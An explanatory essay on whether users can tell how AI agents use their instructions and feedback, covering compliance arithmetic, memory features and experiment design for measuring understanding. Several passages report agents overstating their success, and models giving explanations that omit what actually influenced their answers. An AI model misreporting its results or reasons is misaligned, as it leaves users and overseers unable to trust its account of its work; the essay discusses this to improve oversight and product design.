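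The last step is also uncertain. Anthropic describes memories and instruction files as context rather than enforced settings, and doesn't guarantee strict compliance. It advises users to write specific instructions, keep files short and remove contradictions, because the model may follow either of two conflicting rules. On a related measure, OpenAI's own tests showed ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Even at the 2026 level, many users could still find that ChatGPT doesn't follow their preferences.

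### A heeded instruction can look ignored

Suppose all four steps work, and the agent now follows the instruction at 99% of steps. If each step is independent of the others, the chance that it breaks the instruction at least once in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

So about 63% of such sessions contain a breach. A length of 100 steps is realistic, since SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls. If five such instructions apply at every step, and lapses in one are independent of lapses in the others, the chance of at least one breach in 100 steps is over 99%. To keep the risk for a single instruction below 5%, the agent would have to follow it at more than 99.9% of steps.

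The user, however, notices the one deleted file and not the 99 steps at which nothing went wrong, and naturally concludes that the agent ignored the instruction. Suppose an agent without the instruction would have behaved correctly at 95% of steps anyway. Exactly one breach in 100 steps is then about 12 times as likely with the instruction working as without it. Counting all 100 steps therefore gives the user good evidence that the agent took the instruction into account.

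Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake and approve a correction that had no effect. The agent that never received the instruction breaches it on 5% of steps, so it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing 20 steps without a breach. A user who checks a correction by watching the next 20 steps will therefore often make this mistake.

Real lapses are probably not independent. If compaction removes an instruction that the agent had followed perfectly, the agent may break it repeatedly from then on. A sudden run of breaches therefore suggests that the instruction has dropped out of the context, and it makes sense to check what the software has loaded. A single breach in a long session suggests an ordinary lapse, and repeating the instruction may achieve little.

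A product could help by showing users how often the agent followed their instruction. A user would learn much more from "The agent asked before 41 of 42 deletions" than from an apology for the one it missed. The count has to come from the log of actions, and it should include only the steps where the instruction applied, because an agent that deletes nothing hasn't shown that it will ask first.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

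After the agent breaks the instruction and deletes the file, many users will ask it why. It may reply that it thought the file was temporary. This could be true, but the model has no record of the calculation that led to the deletion, and it produces an answer that fits the conversation as it now stands. If compaction has removed the instruction, the agent may have deleted the file because the instruction was missing, but it is unlikely to say so because it can't see what is missing.

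Researchers have tested such explanations by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

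Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because fluent reasoning can leave out something that affected the result. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are old by now, and current ones may do better or worse. The questions also differ from the long tasks that agents carry out.

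Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat program with a button that prompts the model to explain which instructions it prioritised and how it interpreted the user's feedback. They argue these explanations are more faithful than reasoning written in advance, because the model writes them after the response and can base them on the final text. But an explanation can fit the response and still be wrong about what produced it, because several plausible explanations often fit the same text.

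The button may still be useful. If the explanation shows that the model took "delete anything" to mean only photographs, the user can easily correct the wording. Finding out whether that reading caused the deletion requires changing the instruction and running the task again. If the agent asks before deleting in 19 of 20 runs with the instruction and in 6 of 20 without it, that is strong evidence that the instruction affects what it does, whatever reasons the agent gives. A developer can run this test, though few users will run a task 40 times.

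Statements about results need the same caution as statements about reasons. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That share is small, but a user who has just corrected an agent relies on its word when it reports that the problem is fixed.

### What the product should show

Users can check what a system has stored about them if its memory is visible and editable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 Anthropic began letting people see everything Claude remembers about them, topic by topic, and edit or delete it. If the rule about deleting isn't listed there, it isn't in Claude's memory.

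Users can conclude less from ChatGPT's display. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026) says the memory summary may leave out details the system can still use, so ChatGPT could still be using a rule that the summary doesn't show. Some users can switch back to an older list of separate saved memories. In a forum thread titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person who had used that list as a "lightweight configuration layer" found the change to a summary really disruptive. A summary is easier to read, but somebody who wants to check a particular instruction needs the list.

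Deleting is harder to understand than saving. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copies. In Claude, deleting a conversation used to remove it from memory too, but under the new memory system the memories stay until the user deletes them separately. People who learned the old rule by experience will now expect the wrong result, so a change like this calls for a message when users delete a conversation.

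Notes on which instruction the system applied can establish that a rule was available to the model, but not that it made a difference. ChatGPT can list sources under a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer. Claude Code reports when it recalls memories, and a developer can have it log which instruction files it loaded, when and why. These records are most useful for ruling things out. If the log shows that a file never loaded, for example, rewording its instructions won't help.

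A plan shown before the agent acts lets the user catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. One setup mode in Claude Code asks follow-up questions and presents a proposal before it writes any files. If a plan includes "delete the unused images", the user can object before the agent deletes the photographs. However, the agent may depart from its stated plan many steps later, and people may start approving long plans without reading them. Plans are therefore most useful when they are short and highlight the steps that can't be undone.

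FeedbackGPT has a panel in which the model asks questions to help the user make a vague complaint specific. It also lets people attach comments to particular passages and compare two versions of a response side by side. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, and report that people gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. Because people had all these features at once, we can't tell from the comparison which ones helped. People may also have given better feedback without knowing what it changed.

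A record of changes is the only remedy here that still works weeks later, when nobody remembers the conversation. Claude Code's memory files are plain text and include the time of the last change. A team that keeps its instruction file under version control can see who added a line and restore an earlier version. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans. In organisations that use Claude's chat apps, the audit log doesn't include members' edits to their own memories, so an administrator can't use it to find out why an assistant began to behave differently.

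The most helpful message would combine these records and appear when the user makes the correction. For the rule about deleting, Claude Code could show: "Saved for this project on this computer: 'Ask before deleting anything.' Your colleagues' agents won't see it. The agent may sometimes miss it." After a thumbs-down, ChatGPT could show: "This sends the whole conversation to OpenAI, which may use it to train later models. To change the next reply, type what was wrong." The software that saves or sends the data should produce these messages from what it has done, because messages written by the language model are no more reliable than "I'll remember that."

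Some instructions have to be followed every time, and no message to the agent can guarantee that. If someone must not lose a file, an agent that asks before 99% of deletions will eventually delete one without asking. Claude Code lets users set up a hook, a small program that runs before an action and can block it whatever the model produces. The arithmetic about 100 steps then no longer applies, because the block doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The hook has to cover every way of losing a file, including overwriting it, and most people without programming experience couldn't write one. A developer could give them a switch labelled "Always ask before deleting" that does the same thing.

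## Test whether teachers can tell how their feedback was used

A message such as "Saved for this project on this computer" helps only if people understand it. To test this, a designer needs to ask them questions with known answers about what the feedback did. Asking whether the message was clear isn't enough, because someone may find it clear and still wrongly expect a colleague's agent to follow the rule.

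### Four measures to keep apart

Felt clarity is the teacher's own rating of how clearly the agent used the feedback, as on Krening's scale from 0 to 10. Tested understanding is how often the teacher is right about what the feedback did. Frustration needs its own rating, because a teacher can find an agent clear and still be frustrated by it. Quality of teaching is how well the agent ends up doing what the teacher set out to teach. To compare teachers on this measure, the designer can give them all the same goal, such as the 12-step route that avoids the radiation, and then run each trained agent without exploration.

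None of these can stand in for another. Almost all of Sophie's teachers got the cake baked without understanding the algorithm.

The rating scales are weak. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is popular with researchers, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that it lacks psychometric validation, the statistical work that shows whether a questionnaire measures what it should. Hilpert and colleagues found no validated questionnaire on what people infer about an agent's learning, so they wrote and published their own. One of their early questions asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and they suspect this wording encouraged people to describe the agent as if it were human.

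A designer who has to write new questions should at least ask separately whether teachers enjoyed the agent and whether they felt they understood it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) does this in its survey, with one group of statements like "I enjoyed the AI agent" and another about whether the explanations gave helpful insight, though the answers to both are still opinions.

### Three questions about what the feedback did

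*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects tests with checkable answers. People might predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would make it act differently. These tests concern agents that nobody is teaching, but the tests are easy to adapt.

The designer pauses the game after the teacher says "bad" and asks what the agent will most likely do the next time it reaches that square. The designer then finds the correct answer by running a saved copy of the agent from that square. Half the questions should be about squares where feedback changed the most likely action, and half about squares where it didn't, so that a teacher who assumes the agent always obeys doesn't get full marks. The display has to be off during the test so that teachers can't read the answer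 from it.

**Which feedback caused this change?** The teacher sees the agent's old and new behaviour and chooses from a list of earlier remarks, "all of these" and "none of these". To find the right answer, the designer reruns the training with the same random choices, leaving out a different remark each time. In the earlier Q-learning example, it took five criticisms to stop the agent from going right. If any one of the five is missing, the agent doesn't switch at that point, so the answer is all five. A teacher who chooses only the last one probably thought the first four had failed.

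**What would undo the feedback's effect?** The answer depends on the learning rule. The Q-learner returned to its old habit after one exploratory step to the right that the teacher didn't comment on. A TAMER agent doesn't change when the teacher is silent, and a Newtonian Action Advice agent needs a new command in the same square. The designer can try each option on a copy of the agent.

The same questions apply to a coding agent that has saved the rule about deleting files. Will it ask first in tomorrow's session? Will a colleague's agent also ask first? Which note would the user have to remove to cancel the rule?

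Evaluators can also ask teachers to explain in their own words what the agent did with their feedback. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) scores such explanations by counting the relevant points in them. Counting alone can reward people for saying more, so evaluators should also check each point against the log.

### Scoring the predictions

With four possible actions, a person who guesses gets a quarter of the answers right. The usual correction for guessing is

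score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the proportion correct and c is the proportion expected from guessing. A teacher who predicts 12 of 20 actions correctly has p = 0.6, so the score is (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. Guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1.

Suppose this teacher also rates the agent's clarity at 8 out of 10. The rating and the test score are on different scales, so the difference of 0.33 between them doesn't measure overconfidence. But the rating alone would have suggested that little needed fixing, while the test shows that the teacher was wrong about 8 of the 20 situations. The designer can look at which situations those were. If they are mostly squares where the feedback changed nothing, the teacher is overestimating how much the agent has learned.

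Twenty questions give only a rough score for one person. If someone answers 12 of the 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, or from 0.18 to 0.71 after correcting for guessing. A person would need at least nine correct answers for the score to be surprising from someone who was only guessing.

If the agent goes down on most squares, a person can score well by always answering "down", so Gyevnar and Towers recommend a comparison group that sees no explanation. The agent's randomness can also distort the score by making good teachers look bad. After one criticism, the policy-shaping agent in the earlier example still had about a 48% chance of moving right. A teacher who knew this exactly would predict its next move correctly only 48% of the time, for a corrected score of 0.31. Marking answers against the agent's most likely action is fairer than marking them against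 what it happened to do.

### How far ratings can replace a test

Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve had a highlight that supposedly marked the part the AI had based its classification on. The highlight matched that part exactly for one group, and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for the other three. Everyone practised on 20 curves with the answer shown afterwards, then did 20 more without it.

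| Overlap with the true location | Predictions correct | Corrected for guessing (two classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.09 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.05 |

People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their test results only in the group that saw fully accurate highlights. So a designer who relied on the ratings would have had no warning when the display was misleading.

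Even accurate highlights didn't help everyone. Some people who saw them predicted very well and others stayed near chance, so the average describes few of them. Only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern that separated the classes, and some who predicted well named the wrong one. This is a good reason to ask about causes as well as predictions.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), by contrast, people's ratings of how well they understood their code did correlate with their test results. This may be because programmers can run their code and see it fail, whereas teachers rarely get such a check on their beliefs about an agent. The experiment also suggests that one kind of test is not enough, because people who had worked with a coding agent understood their code less well than people who had used a chatbot, but could extend it just as well.

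*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews further evidence that people can find an explanation highly comprehensible and still misinterpret it.

### Tests that also teach

Tests can teach as well as measure understanding. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used tests to teach people how two simulated agents behave. One agent delivered packages and could cross mud or walk round it, and the other could fetch a skateboard to travel with less effort. People knew which factors influenced each agent's choices but had to work out how much weight each factor carried.

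There were three groups of 68 people. The first only watched demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they were wrong. The third did the same, but a wrong answer also led to a remedial demonstration and more tests until they understood the lesson. The typical total number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups.

Everyone then predicted the agents' routes in new surroundings. Lee and colleagues scored these predictions by regret, which is the reward for the agent's best route minus the reward for the predicted route. Suppose the delivery agent loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each step. If avoiding the mud takes four extra steps, the best route goes through it, and a person who predicts the detour has a regret of 4 − 3 = 1. Unlike a count of right and wrong answers, regret is small when the predicted route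 is almost as good as the best one.

Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with tests and remedial instruction, which is 43% lower. The group with tests but no remedial instruction averaged 0.29, which did not differ reliably from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task. Some of it may have come from practice at answering test questions, which the demonstrations-only group never had.

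People's own ratings did not reflect the improvement. The three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they now understood the agent's strategy (p = 0.41), although the ratings did show that people found the skateboard task harder. On that task, people who had tests without remedial instruction also rated the teaching as less usable than people who had no tests did. Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their understanding and get no help with it.

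Nobody in this experiment gave the agents feedback, so the results don't show whether the method would help people see how an agent used their feedback. That would be easy to test. After a command, the program could ask the teacher what the agent will do on its next visit, show what it does, and offer a second example if the teacher was wrong. A few of these questions at the start of a lesson might help more than a permanent display.

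### Controls that satisfy people and do nothing

A display can also make people happier without telling them anything. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people controls for a social media feed, some that worked and others that acted at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves. Teachers who blame themselves will keep trying new ways of saying "bad" to an agent that isn't using the word, instead of reporting a fault.

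The effect may be smaller than it first seemed. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) puts the original gain from a sham slider at about one point on a seven-point scale. In the paper's experiment, 762 people browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider, a sham slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

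The original slider may have been useful by accident, because that feed showed ten posts at a time and moving even the sham slider brought up new ones. In the later experiment, people could scroll instead. Those who used a slider, real or sham, probably felt slightly more in control and more satisfied. But only 28% of the sham group chose to use theirs, so the slider may not have caused the difference. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* adds to the doubt with 17 experiments on 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it really improved their chances.

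So a designer can't assume whether a placebo effect explains a good rating. The designer can find out by including a sham version of the display and making sure it isn't accidentally useful.

### An experiment that separates opacity from disobedience

The experiments with advice agents did not separate opacity from disobedience as causes of frustration. A two-by-two design could do so by varying whether the agent complies at once or learns slowly, and whether people can see the effect of their feedback.

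Each participant teaches two agents by giving commands, and half the participants start with each agent. The prompt agent carries out a command immediately and remembers it. Each command makes the slow learner only somewhat more likely to take that action in that square, so it needs several. Both agents show a confirmation such as "Received: down" after each command, so participants know it arrived.

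The researchers randomly split people into three groups. The first gets no extra information. The second also sees the effect of their feedback, for example "The agent now goes down from here about 4 times in 10, up from 3." The third sees the same kind of message, but for the slow learner the numbers are copied from another person's session. For the prompt agent, the third group's messages are true, because false ones would be obvious within a few steps. The researchers should tell this group about the deception afterwards.

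For each agent, the session goes as follows:

1. Explain the aim and the commands, but not how the agent learns.
2. Let the person teach for a fixed time, and ask for a frustration rating after the first few commands and again at the end.
3. Ask for the clarity rating before the test, since a person who has just failed a test may mark the agent down for it.
4. Turn the display off and ask the three kinds of question.
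5. Run the finished agent without exploration and score it against the aim.

The early frustration rating is taken after a few commands, when the slow learner has hardly changed for anybody. People who see the display may teach better, so by the end they might be less frustrated simply because their agent performs better.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The true display reduces frustration about equally with both agents | Opacity is frustrating in itself |
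| It reduces frustration only with the slow learner | Opacity matters mainly when the agent doesn't obey |
| It raises test scores but not comfort, and the slow learner stays more frustrating | People mind the disobedience even when they understand it |
| True and sham displays reduce frustration equally, but only the true one raises test scores | The comfort comes from having a display, not from what it says |
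| Clarity ratings rise and test scores don't | The display creates false confidence |
| Test scores rise and teaching doesn't improve | People understand the agent but can't tell it what it needs to know |

The same experiment could test the Insight signal by replacing the caption with a light that brightens as the agent's errors grow. The sham light would brighten just as often, but at moments copied from someone else's session.

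### How many people it takes

Many of the experiments on teachable agents are too small for this. When each person tries two versions, the smallest effect that n people can reliably reveal is roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) / √n

in units of the standard deviation of people's differences between the versions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For 24 people, d is 0.57, and a correction for small samples brings it to about 0.6. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the ten-point frustration scale, a display that lowers frustration by one point would usually go undetected. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 90 people.

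The design above needs more participants because it tests whether the gap between the two agents is smaller for people who see the display. Detecting an effect of 0.6 in this comparison between groups takes about 45 people per group, or 135 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group.

Even a careful plan can underestimate how much people's scores will vary. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 0.173, but it was 0.237 in the group with fully accurate highlights. The 6.6-point drop from the 100% group to the 85% group was therefore inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly have been anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. A pilot with a dozen people would give a rough idea of the spread.

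However, they decided in advance that fewer than two extra errors in 20 would count as a negligible loss, and tested for that directly. This let them conclude that the step from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference.

### Where such tests go wrong

Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it well. The opposite shortcut is to replace people with a simulated teacher. This works well for checking whether a caption is faithful, since a program can give thousands of commands and compare each caption with what the agent then does. But a simulated teacher can't misread the caption or lose patience, as a person can.

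Short sessions, such as the roughly four minutes per agent in Krening and Feigh's 2019 experiment, favour an agent that obeys over one that remembers. Asking the same prediction questions in a second session the next day would show whether people know what the agent has kept, and this delay is essential when testing a chatbot with saved memory.

Testing a display on experts makes it look clearer than it is, because they can work out the answers from what they know about the algorithm. Five of the nine people Hilpert and colleagues interviewed had some experience of reinforcement learning. All of Baer's participants had a degree and about a third had a technical background, yet many predicted no better than chance. People without that education might find such a display even harder.

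The analysis also needs to include people who give up. Srivastava and colleagues sensibly told participants that they could stop training an agent if it became too frustrating. People who stop early have seen less of the agent and will probably score lower on the test, so the frustration may have caused the low score, not the other way around. If the analysis leaves these people out, the worst display may appear to be the best, because only those who could tolerate it remain.
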